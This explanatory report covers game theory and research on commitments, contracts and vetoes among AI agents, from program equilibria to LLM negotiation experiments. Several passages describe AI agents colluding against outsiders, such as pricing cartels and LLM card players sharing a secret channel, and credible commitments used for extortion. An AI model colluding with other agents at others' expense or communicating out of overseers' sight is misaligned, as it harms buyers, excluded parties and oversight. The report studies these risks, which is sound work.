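# Commitments and Vetoes Among AI Agents: Stable Cooperation or Collusion

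## Commitments, vetoes and collusion: the terms and two worked games

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal for a person or an organisation and act without asking for approval at every step. Most new ones run on large language models (LLMs). In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect groups of such agents to spread from trading and military advice into energy management, transport and personal assistance. Agents that work for different people will then have to deal with one another to share a road or a fishery, buy and sell, or settle a dispute.

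Agents often fail to cooperate, even when both would gain, because neither can be sure the other will keep a bargain. An old remedy is to let them bind themselves through promises that carry a penalty if broken, contracts that a third party enforces, or rights to block each other's moves. But these devices also let agents collude against others. Two fishing fleets can sign a contract to avoid overfishing a lake, and two shops can sign one to keep prices high.

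Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Much of the field assumes that agents cannot make binding agreements. Cooperative game theory, a lesser-known branch, allows them to, as *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) explains. Two small games, one from each side of the problem, illustrate the terms.

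### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. The name comes from a story in which the agents are suspects in separate cells and cooperating means staying silent. Each entry in the table gives the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
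| First agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, an agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other agent defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Each agent therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 2. A game like this, in which each agent gains by defecting although all would be better off if all cooperated, is called a social dilemma.

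A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. Mutual defection is one, because an agent that switches to cooperation lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Under mutual cooperation, an agent can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting, so that is not an equilibrium. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that both agents already know the whole game, so better understanding or more talk would not help them. They lack a way to make binding promises.

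### Commitments

A commitment is a step an agent takes that makes abandoning a later course of action impossible or disadvantageous. Hammond and colleagues add that a commitment is credible when the other agents believe that the agent will follow through. Some commitments remove options, as when an invading force burns its boats. Others leave every option open but penalize some of them, as when a contract sets a penalty for breach.

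Dafoe and colleagues further distinguish unilateral commitments, which an agent can make alone, from multilateral ones, which take effect only when several agents consent. They also distinguish unconditional commitments from conditional ones, whose content depends on what others do or have committed to do.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much the condition matters. If one agent commits to cooperate whatever the other does, the other gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, so it defects and leaves the committed agent with 0. If the agent instead commits to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other must choose between 2 for joint cooperation and 1 for joint defection. It then cooperates, even though both agents are as selfish as before. This commitment only requires a way to make one agent's move depend on the other's, and software offers ways that people lack, such as programs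 that read each other's code before they act. A stable set of such programs is called a program equilibrium.

A contract produces the same result through payments. Here, a contract is an enforceable agreement that changes the parties' payoffs according to their actions. If both agents sign a contract that fines any defector more than 1, defecting yields less than 2 against a cooperator and less than 0 against a defector, so cooperating is better in either case.

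Contracts are multilateral, and Dafoe and colleagues suspect that most conditional commitments in society are too, because an agent acting alone finds it hard to bind itself to a complicated pattern of behaviour. But the distinction is not sharp, because unilateral conditional promises can together work like one joint agreement. For example, under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each participating US state promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, provided that enough other states promise the same.

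Reputation or a mediator can also back a commitment. A mediator is a third party to which agents may delegate their moves, and it acts by a published rule that depends on who has delegated. AI adds more ways to commit. Hammond and colleagues observe that an AI system could commit to erasing private information that someone has shown it, while a person cannot forget at will. Automated contracts and tamper-resistant hardware may let agents commit without a central authority. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), LLM agents already negotiate the terms of their contracts and carry them out.

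Dafoe and colleagues raise the possibility that multilateral devices favour cooperation more than unilateral ones do. This has some merit, because a party whose consent is required can hold out for a share of the gain. But a contract requires only its signatories' consent, so anyone else it affects can't hold out in this way.

### A market with three sellers

Three AI agents sell the same product, each for a different firm. Each agent chooses how much to sell, the price is 120 minus the total amount sold, and production costs nothing. If the other two sell *R* in total, an agent that sells *q* earns *q* × (120 − *R* − *q*), which is highest at *q* = (120 − *R*)/2.

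When each seller pursues its own profit, all three settle at selling 30, the best reply to the 60 that the other two sell. The price is 30 and each earns 900. A cartel is a group of sellers that jointly restrict output or raise prices. Here it would choose the total output that brings in the most money, which is 60. Each member then sells 20 at a price of 60 and earns 1,200. If one member cheats while the other two still sell 20 each, its most profitable choice is to sell 40. The price falls to 40, the cheat earns 1,600 and the other two earn 800 each.

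Consumer surplus measures the buyers' gain, which is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid. In this market it equals half the square of total output.

| | Output of each seller | Price | Profit of each seller | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 900, 900, 900 | 4,050 |
| Cartel | 20, 20, 20 | 60 | 1,200, 1,200, 1,200 | 1,800 |
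| One cheat | 40, 20, 20 | 40 | 1,600, 800, 800 | 3,200 |

The sellers face a social dilemma, and if each may choose only between 20 and 30, it is a three-player prisoner's dilemma. When both others sell 20, a seller earns 1,500 by selling 30 and 1,200 by selling 20. When only one of them sells 20, the figures are 1,200 and 1,000, and when neither does, 900 and 800. Each seller therefore earns more by selling 30 whatever the others do, but all three earn more if they all sell 20 (1,200 each) than if they all sell 30 (900 each). By the usual labels, a seller that restricts its output "cooperates" and one that serves more customers "defects", so cooperation in this game is a cartel. Compared with all three selling 30, the cartel gains the sellers 900 in total and costs the buyers 2,250. The difference of 1,350 is the value of sales that no longer happen.

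Every instrument that let the two prisoners cooperate also works for a cartel. Cheating gains a member 400, so a contract with a fine above 400 stops it, and sellers could write the same condition into their programs. A cartel may also rely on its exit rule, which determines what happens to the remaining members when one leaves. A seller that leaves earns 1,600 if the other two stay bound to 20 each. If the agreement instead lapses and all three go back to competing, it earns 900, which is less than it earned as a member.

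Threats need a stricter idea of equilibrium. Suppose sellers two and three choose first, and seller one announces that it will sell 40 if each of them keeps to 20 and will otherwise flood the market until the price is zero. If they believe this, they sell 20 each and earn 800, since anything else earns them nothing. Seller one earns 1,600 and has no reason to change, so the three strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if seller two sells 50 anyway, flooding would earn seller one nothing, while selling 25 would earn it 625. Seller one therefore backs down, and seller two earns 1,250.

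A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that remains a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches, so it contains no empty threats. Seller one's plan fails this test. It would pass if seller one could hand the decision to a program that floods the market automatically and nobody can switch off, because seller one would then have no later chance to back down.

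### When cooperation counts as collusion

Collusion here means cooperation that benefits its participants at the expense of others. The everyday sense is narrower: Hammond and colleagues find no universal definition, but note that the word generally refers to secretive cooperation and that most classic examples also break some law, rule or ethical standard. These criteria are hard to apply to AI agents. It may be difficult to attribute intent to a pricing algorithm, and the line between explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, where they don't, may blur when machines exchange information in ways unlike human speech.

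Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, offered a general formal definition. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, restate it in terms of payoffs alone. Take two joint behaviours, A and B, where a joint behaviour lays down what every agent does, and write Uₖ(A) for the total reward that agent k can expect under A. Then B is collusive relative to A if there are at least two colluders and at least one victim, nobody is both, and

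- Uⱼ(B) > Uⱼ(A) for every colluder j,
- Uᵢ(B) < Uᵢ(A) for every victim i.

This is the weak form. The strong form also requires both A and B to be Nash equilibria. Zeng and Rudzicz test only the weak form, arguing that LLM agents need not play equilibria. In one of their experiments, four LLM players played a bluffing card game, and two of them shared a secret channel. An allied player averaged 31.80 points a game with the channel, compared with 10.33 without it. The average for the other two players was 3.06 with the channel and 3.89 without it. Both inequalities hold, and neither depends on the players' intentions.

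With competition as A and the cartel as B, the three sellers' cartel meets the definition of collusion, but only if the buyers count as players. If they are left out, every player gains, so there is no victim and no collusion. Similarly, in the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects who both keep silent have a victim once the prosecutor is counted as a player. Much of the argument about agreements between AI agents is about whom to count.

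Whether an outcome counts as collusive also depends on the baseline. Suppose the baseline, A, is a market in which each seller offers 40 and the price is zero. Relative to A, ordinary competition at 30 each is weakly collusive, because every seller gains 900 and consumer surplus falls from 7,200 to 4,050. The strong form avoids this odd result because offering 40 each is not an equilibrium (a seller that cut back to 20 would earn 400). But it also does not count a cartel as collusive in a single round of play, because each member would rather cheat. Strong collusion requires something that keeps the colluders from deviating, and a binding commitment can do this.

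*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) rejects definitions by outcome and instead defines collusion by how agents would react to one another. Under its definition, two LLM sellers that keep their prices high form a cartel only if, when one lowered its price, the other would cut its own far enough that the first seller would lose by its move. A record of high prices cannot show whether the rival would do so. For example, if each of the three sellers wrongly believed that the price was 80 minus total output, honest competition would lead each to sell 20, the same quantity as in the cartel, without any agreement or punishment. The buyers would be just as badly off, but the remedy would be a better estimate of demand, since there would be no cartel to break up. The payoff definition is the better guide to who is harmed, but one has to know the sellers' strategies to find out why the harm persists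 and what to do about it.

### Four kinds of veto

A veto is a right to block either a contract or an action. A contract veto lets each party refuse a proposed contract, which then does not take effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means neither player has to accept terms worth less than 1, the payoff from mutual defection. An action veto lets an agent block a particular action of another agent. If each prisoner can block the other's defection, only mutual cooperation remains. Similarly, no seller can cheat on the cartel if each seller can block any output above 20.

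A decision veto is the right of one member to block a group decision and keep the status quo. In the model of *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026), a member with a veto can guarantee itself a minimum payoff in every round, whatever the others do. This protects a weak member from a hostile majority, but it also protects a stubborn member, because no punishment can push the veto holder's payoff below that minimum.

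A veto that others lack can be very valuable. Suppose that any two of three agents can win a prize of 1. No division is stable. If each gets a third, two of them can leave and take a half each, and under any other split some pair can also gain by leaving. Now suppose instead that one agent belongs to every winning coalition. Game theorists call such an agent a veto player. As *Sharing Rewards in Cooperative Connectivity Games* (2014) sets out, all-or-nothing games like these have a stable division exactly when there is at least one veto player, and a division that gives the other agents nothing is stable. If there is only one veto player, it takes the whole prize.

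A membership veto is the right of existing members to refuse a newcomer. If a fourth seller joined the market and all four competed, each would sell 24 and earn 576, so each of the three incumbents would gain 324 by keeping it out. Buyers' surplus would then stay at 4,050 instead of rising to 4,608. If they vetoed the newcomer, the incumbents would form a bloc, a group of agents bound to each other that excludes some of those it affects. The buyers and the rejected seller would be outsiders, who are affected by the agreement but have no say in it.

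### Three views

One view is that commitments, contracts and vetoes make cooperation among AI agents stable, because they remove the gain from defecting and let each party refuse a bad bargain. A second view is that they lead to cartels and exclusive blocs, because they remove the temptation to cheat, which is often all that protects outsiders. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) reports growing concern that AI agents could learn to collude as human competitors have. A third view is that they lead to deadlock, threats and conflict, because an agent that can bind itself to a promise can bind itself just as firmly to a refusal or a demand.

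Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". They expect people to build it into AI systems because it enables cooperation, but warn that it can also enable extortion. They note that ransomware works better when the hacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's data once they pay.

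## How conditional commitments make cooperation stable

The argument that commitments make cooperation stable rests on theorems about agents that can make their behaviour depend on what others have committed to do. Most of these theorems start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

### Why a simple promise is not enough

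A promise without conditions works when only one side is tempted to cheat. Suppose a buyer's agent decides whether to pay in advance, and a seller's agent, once paid, decides whether to ship the goods. If the buyer pays and the seller ships, each gains 2. If the seller takes the money and keeps the goods, it gains 3 and the buyer loses 1. If the buyer doesn't pay, neither gains anything. Without a commitment, the buyer expects the seller to cheat and doesn't pay. If the seller can bind itself to ship, the buyer pays and both gain 2. Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2009) found in *Bilateral commitment* that in some games, agents can reach an outcome that beats every Nash equilibrium of the original game just by ruling out some of their own actions.

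The prisoner's dilemma is not one of those games, because both sides are tempted to defect. *Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) studies agents that first commit to some of their strategies and then play the game that remains. This doesn't help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because each agent defects whatever the other has committed to.

If agents play a known number of rounds without commitments, they defect in the last round, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Unilateral commitment in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1998) adds an opening stage in which each agent can publicly bind itself to a subset of its strategies. If enough rounds follow, there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which both cooperate to the end. Renou also found that the power to commit can lead to efficient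 results in such games. An agent that binds itself to one strategy for many rounds has in effect made a conditional commitment, because the strategy specifies how it will respond to the other agent's earlier moves.

Conditional promises are easy to get wrong, however. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both agents promise to match the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each satisfy the promises. If one agent promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both promises. These problems arise because the promises are circular, with each agent's move defined in terms of the other's.

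Kalai and colleagues avoid circular promises by letting each promise depend on the wording of the other rather than on the move that results from it. Both wordings are fixed before anyone moves, so every pair of promises can lead to exactly one outcome.

### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can make promises of this sort. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 article by Howard. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave it the form that later work builds on, in which each player submits a program that can inspect the text of the others before it outputs a move. Tennenholtz relies on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

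In the prisoner's dilemma, his program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets 1 at best. Neither player therefore gains by switching, even though they play only once and can't punish a defector in a later round.

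The table shows what happens when the players can choose between this program ("match") and two simpler ones. The first player's payoff comes first.

| | Match | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Always cooperate | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Always defect | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

"Match" earns at least as much as the alternatives whatever the other player submits, and it earns more against another "match". It also exploits a program that always cooperates, so a player needs no goodwill to submit it. But two players who both submit "always defect" are also in equilibrium, since neither can do better by switching alone. Kalai and colleagues describe the same pattern with divorce lawyers. A couple can settle amicably if each spouse hires a lawyer known to be flexible with flexible lawyers and aggressive with everyone else.

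Tennenholtz then extended the construction to every game with finitely many players and moves. The shared program contains a joint plan and, for each player, a punishment that the others will carry out if that player submits a different program. The punishment limits the player's best possible payoff to the lowest level the others can enforce, which game theorists call the player's threat point. In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat point is 1, because an agent can always defect and the worst the other agent can do is defect too.

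With such programs, players can sustain any payoffs they could reach by choosing their moves independently (at random if they like), as long as each player gets at least its threat point. Such results are called folk theorems because game theorists knew one for repeated games long before anyone published it. In a repeated game, the fear of later punishment deters players from deviating. Here the other programs punish a deviation in the same round, because they have already read the deviating program's code.

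### Cooperation that survives a change of code

The match program defects against any text that differs from its own by even a single space. If two programmers both want to cooperate but name a variable differently, their programs defect against each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". The devices of Kalai and colleagues have the same weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, cite Peters and Szentes's criticism that these devices cooperate only with the exact devices in the equilibrium. This is a serious problem for AI agents from different developers, who have little reason to write identical code.

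One repair is to search for a proof instead of comparing texts. The program looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If a proof of S exists, both programs find it and cooperate, so S is true. Their proof system can itself prove that if S has a proof, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. A proof of S therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate, even if the rest of their code differs. A defector can't exploit them, because a sound system has no proof that a defector will cooperate.

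In practice the proof search must have a limit, and both programs must run long enough to find the proof. The method also requires an opponent whose behaviour we can prove something about, and nobody knows how to prove much about the behaviour of a large neural network.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simpler program. With a small probability ε, it cooperates outright. Otherwise, it simulates what the other program would do against it and copies that move. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until at some level one cooperates outright. Every level above copies that move, so both programs cooperate. If ε is 0.05, the chain is 20 runs long on average. The program resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, but it needs only one round.

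A short calculation shows why defecting against it doesn't pay. Let *p* be the probability that the opponent cooperates. Then the program itself cooperates with probability *q* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*. An agent in this prisoner's dilemma gains 2 when the other cooperates and gives up 1 by cooperating itself, so the opponent can expect

1 + 2*q* − *p* = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*.

The opponent's payoff rises with *p* whenever ε is below one half. When ε is 0.05, an opponent gets 1.1 by always defecting and 2 by always cooperating.

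Simulation handles trivial differences in code much better. As Cooper and colleagues point out, programs that simulate their opponents respond identically to any two programs that behave the same way. But simulation takes computing time, which grows quickly with the number of players. With three players, a program that doesn't cooperate outright must simulate two others. At ε = 0.05, each run then starts 1.9 new runs on average, so the simulations can multiply without end. DiGiovanni and Clifton, who extended Oesterheld's approach, found a way to make the programs stop when there are more than two players.

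DiGiovanni and Clifton also dealt with private information, which can prevent a bargain even between agents that keep their promises. In one of their examples, a country could avoid a war by proving that its army is strong, but the inspectors who confirm this would also discover its weak point, which the rival could attack. If the country must disclose everything or nothing, it may stay silent and end up in a war that both sides would rather avoid. A conditional device solves this by disclosing the information only to a rival whose own device is bound to the agreed settlement. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with such devices can sustain any feasible payoffs that leave each agent, given what it privately knows, at least as well off as it would be if the others punished it.

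### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues proved the most general result for two players whose payoffs are common knowledge. Take any game between them with finitely many moves. Let a joint plan be any probability distribution over pairs of moves, write uᵢ for the payoff that player i can expect from it, and write vᵢ for player i's threat point. Then there is a single set of commitment devices with which the players can reach, in a Nash equilibrium, the payoffs of every joint plan that satisfies

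uᵢ ≥ vᵢ for both players.

The devices are voluntary in a strict sense. Each player can still make any move without a commitment, and the other player's device cannot detect which of these moves the player has picked. The authors add that the same technique works for more than two players, provided those who punish a deviator can coordinate their moves.

The theorem goes further than Tennenholtz's because joint plans can include lotteries. In one of the paper's examples, each of two players can fight or relinquish. Each gets 2 if both fight and 0 if both relinquish. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. The players get the best equal outcome by tossing a coin to decide who fights, which gives each 5 on average. If they randomize independently, they sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish, so the most they can each get on average is 3.125, when each fights with probability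 5/8.

The players can run the lottery without a third party. Each submits the name of a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back move. If the names match, the devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The plan might be that the first player fights and the second relinquishes if the result is below 0.5, and the reverse otherwise. As long as one player picks its number at random, every result is equally likely, so the other cannot bias the lottery. The loser would rather fight than relinquish, but its device has already fixed its move. If the names differ, both players make their fall-back move, which here is to fight, and a player that departed from the agreed plan gets at most 2.

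The theorem does not guarantee that the agents reach the good outcome. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is still an equilibrium, and so are many lopsided deals. For example, the second agent might always cooperate while the first defects 40% of the time. The first agent then averages 2.4 and the second 1.2. The second agent has no reason to name a different plan, because the first would then defect, leaving the second with at most 1. This deal is as stable as equal division. If each agent names the plan it prefers, the plans don't match and both agents defect.

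*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier version of the paper by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, acknowledges that players need "substantial coordination" to achieve anything better than their punishments. The published version compares the players to a buyer and seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where nothing happens unless both sign the same one. They will probably manage that if they can talk first. But talk alone gives them no reason to settle on the fairer contract, and an agent with a stubborn negotiator may well get the 2.4. The paper also mentions the option of offering a narrower set of devices that leads only to efficient or fair outcomes, but then someone outside the game has to decide what is fair.

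The theorem also takes only the players' payoffs into account. If the players are the three sellers from the market example, the outcomes the theorem supports include the cartel's profits of 1,200 each.

### Agents that learn to commit

Commitment devices that respond to one another are awkward to build. Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, object that the set of possible commitments is potentially infinite and that agents have to reveal their strategies or source code. They instead have agents negotiate briefly before every move. Each agent proposes an action for itself, then sees all the proposals and accepts or rejects the full set. If everyone accepts, the proposals become binding for that step. Otherwise, each agent acts as it likes.

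Conditional commitments are enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both agents propose cooperation and accept only if the other has proposed it too. If one agent proposes defection instead, the other rejects the proposal and both defect. Refusing the deal also leads to mutual defection. But mutual defection is an equilibrium too, so the agents still have to find the better one.

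Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which agents adjust their behaviour by trial and error to raise their rewards. Each agent learns what to propose, when to accept and how to act when there is no deal. In ordinary independent learning, an agent treats the others as part of its surroundings. The method used by Zhu and colleagues instead lets an agent calculate how changing its proposal would affect the others' willingness to accept and, through that, its own reward. In one version, the agents have direct access to each other's policies during training, and in another they must estimate them. The researchers also tested an optional training penalty for proposals that would leave any agent worse off than having no deal.

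They compared their agents with independent learners, agents that can delegate to a mediator trained to maximize total reward, and agents that can sign contracts to transfer rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, their agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation almost every time, and kept defecting when they had no deal. The independent learners and the contract agents soon settled on mutual defection. One version of the mediator came second, and another failed to settle on either outcome.

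The second test was a 16-step game for two agents on a line of squares. At every step, an agent gains one point for each square it has advanced from its starting end and loses two for each square the other has advanced. Each agent scores higher by advancing, but both lose points if they advance equally. The committing agents learned to stay at their starting ends, which gave them a total score of zero. None of the other methods achieved this result.

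In the third game, one agent can gain 2 only if the other gives up 1, so no deal over a single step benefits both. Zhu and colleagues let their agents commit to several steps at a time, and the agents learned to take turns. Each then gains 1 over every two steps, while agents without such a deal gain nothing.

Another experiment used groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents that could contribute to a common pool. The pool grew by half and was shared equally, so in the largest group an agent got back only 0.15 of each unit it contributed. Most agents still learned to contribute, and they accepted the joint proposals more than 99% of the time.

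These games are small, and the comparison somewhat favors the new method. The researchers attribute the contract agents' failure in the prisoner's dilemma partly to the lack of a hand-picked set of contracts, so it doesn't show that contracts work badly in general. The result for larger groups comes from the version that penalizes harmful proposals. This builds some concern for others into an agent's proposals, although the agent still decides selfishly whether to accept. Still, the experiments show that selfish learners can find the cooperative equilibrium, which the folk theorems only prove to exist. The agents also learned to reject a deal in which they would cooperate while the other defected, and to accept one in which the roles were reversed.

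### What can bind a software agent

In these experiments, the simulated environment carried out every deal the agents accepted, and the theorems also assume that commitment devices work. Outside a simulation, something else has to carry out the deals.

Readable code matches the theory most closely. But Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts that it suits systems that are trained rather than designed, since they may be as opaque to each other as human brains are. Two LLM agents could check that they run on the same model, but they may still have different instructions and memories, and neither can easily confirm that the code it is shown is the code the other agent runs. Leskelä adds that an agent could secretly change something in its environment that lets it defect, then rebuild itself to be fully readable.

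An opaque agent can instead hand a single decision to a short program that anyone can understand. This works for simple promises, but Leskelä expects most interesting contracts to be too complicated for it. A simple trigger may also go off when it shouldn't, as in the false alarms that nearly led to nuclear launches.

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and they move money automatically when certain conditions hold. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) considers them more promising in the short term than commitment devices that rely on social norms or physical force. One agent can publish a contract that pays another under stated conditions, and the other can check the terms before relying on them. The main limitation is that a blockchain has no record of most facts about the world. A contract about the condition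 of a building needs a trustworthy source of that information, and whoever controls the source can decide who gets paid. Automatic execution also makes mistakes expensive, because an agent that has misunderstood its user may commit funds to a project the user doesn't want.

Agents that use a mediator don't need to understand each other, but they all have to trust the mediator. Leskelä discusses a related idea, an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of the agents, which would check whether they intend to keep their promises. It is unclear how much more power it would need, since researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of a small worm and still understand little of how they work together. The arbitrator would also need more computing power as the agents improved, and the gains from their bargains might not cover the cost.

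The need for verification partly supports the optimistic view, because an agent that wants to trade has reason to help check the other side's promise, while the target of a threat can refuse to verify it. Leskelä therefore expects AI systems to find it easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion, except when they use crude automatic devices, which suit threats well.

The law might also enforce commitments between agents. An AI agent is not a legal person, but someone can answer for what it does. Chan and colleagues propose systems that verify the identity of a person or company and link it to an agent, much as a number plate links a car to its keeper. The identity could stay hidden unless a court needed it. This link would help prove that an agent signed a contract on its owner's behalf. But many online services know their users only by pseudonym, and people can strip identifying data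 from what an agent sends. It is also unclear when the law should enforce commitments between agents at all.

Finally, an owner can defeat some of these devices without tampering with them. Chan and colleagues give the example of modifying an agent's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it will take the promised action. The user can still shut the agent down. This problem doesn't arise in Tennenholtz's model, where the programs run and the players move immediately. But if two agents read each other's code and agree to exchange services next month, either owner can switch off its agent before the exchange happens.

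An owner can break an agent's promise by shutting the agent down, so promises that take time to fulfil need to be backed by something the owner cannot switch off, such as a deposit in a smart contract or the owner's legal liability. Both outlast the agent, but they make a breach costly rather than impossible. A deposit of 2 deters an owner who would gain 1 from a breach, but if the gain later rises to 10, the owner will shut the agent down and forfeit the deposit.

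## Contracts that any party can refuse: theory and experiments with AI agents

A deposit gives an agent a reason to keep its own promise. Agents can also pay others to change their behavior, as when a fishing village pays a factory upstream to stop polluting. Each agent might commit to such payments on its own, or the agents might sign a contract that takes effect only if every party accepts it. Such contracts can succeed where one-sided promises fail, even though any party can block the deal.

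### How one-sided payments can fail

In *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005), Jackson and Wilkie analyzed games in which players first make binding offers to pay each other amounts that depend on how they then play. They found that such offers don't always lead to an efficient outcome, even when the players know everything about the game and contracts cost nothing to make.

A prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 3.5 instead of 3 illustrates the problem. The other payoffs are still 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. Suppose each agent promises to pay the other 1.6 for cooperating. Before subtracting any payment it owes, an agent then earns 3.6 by cooperating and 3.5 by defecting if the other cooperates, and 1.6 by cooperating and 1 by defecting if the other defects. Both agents therefore cooperate, the payments cancel out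 and each ends up with 2.

But the first agent can do better by promising to pay the second agent 3 if the first agent cooperates, and 1.1 if the first agent defects while the second cooperates. The payment of 3 is a fine on the first agent's own cooperation, and it guarantees that the first agent will defect. The second agent then gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. The first agent earns 3.5 − 1.1 = 2.4, up from 2, and the second agent's payoff falls from 2 to 1.1.

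The second agent can't prevent this by choosing a different promise. Whatever it offers to pay, the first agent can commit to defecting and pay the second just enough to cooperate, which earns the first at least 2.5, minus a trivial amount. The second agent could do the same to the first. Mutual cooperation yields only 4 in total, which isn't enough to give both agents 2.5, so no pair of promises can sustain it.

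The manoeuvre works only if the payoff for defecting alone is high enough. When that payoff is 3, as in the original game, the manoeuvre earns just under 2, so it isn't worth trying. In an example from Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005), mutual cooperation gives the two players 10 and 13, and the manoeuvre would leave them with about 9 and 10. Charness and colleagues also cite a 1997 result by Ziss that the efficient outcome cannot be reached in certain prisoner's dilemmas. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Jackson and Wilkie's result more broadly, as showing that one-sided payments will not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. That is too strong for the version with a payoff of 3, because if each agent promises exactly 1 for the other's cooperation, neither can gain by promising anything else. Cooperation is still fragile there, because each agent then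 earns the same whether it cooperates or defects.

One-sided promises are limited because an agent can use them to reward the other but not to fine it. In the example with the stronger temptation, an agent that wanted both agents to cooperate would have to pay the other 1.5 to make up for the lost chance to defect. A fine for defecting would have the same effect at no cost, because nobody pays it if everyone cooperates. But no agent would let another fine it at will, so fines need consent. Tewolde and colleagues note that later work has turned to payments made in small steps, or to contracts that take effect only once the players accept them.

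### A fine of 1.5

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, studied contracts that any agent can veto. One agent proposes a contract before the game starts. If every agent accepts, the contract applies throughout the game. If any agent refuses, they play the original game. The contract can move reward from one agent to another, depending on what they do and the situation they are in.

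Their first example is the usual prisoner's dilemma with 3 subtracted from every payoff. The contract makes any defector pay the other agent 1.5. With the 3 added back, the payoffs under the contract are as follows.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| First agent defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now gives each agent 0.5 more than defecting, whatever the other does, so both cooperate if they sign. If either refuses, both defect and get 1, so both prefer to sign.

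Christoffersen and colleagues compare such contracts with two weaker devices. The first, "gifting", lets an agent hand over some of its reward during the game, but because no agent is bound to give, it leaves the game's Nash equilibria unchanged. The second lets agents commit to particular actions without transferring reward, which fails when cooperation requires one agent to make a sacrifice. In the game Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. No agent would commit to cleaning while the others eat, but it might clean if they gave it some of their reward for each piece of waste it removed.

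### Why the proposer takes the whole gain

The main result in *Get It in Writing*, Theorem 3.1, is that every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents the highest total reward they could achieve together, provided that contracts can depend on every situation and every combination of actions and can transfer large enough amounts. The theorem applies to games in which the agents move through a series of situations that all of them can observe. Contracts must allow transfers of up to R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest reward an agent can get in one step and γ, which is below 1, is the factor by which a reward shrinks in value with each step of delay. An agent can collect at most this amount over the whole game, which is 100 times R when γ is 0.99.

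This goes well beyond the folk theorems for commitment devices, under which mutual defection is still an equilibrium. The proof relies on the proposer's self-interest. Let W be the highest possible total reward, and let vⱼ be what agent j would get if there were no contract. The proposer can keep at most

W − (the sum of vⱼ over all the other agents),

because if it took more, at least one of the others would get less than its vⱼ and refuse.

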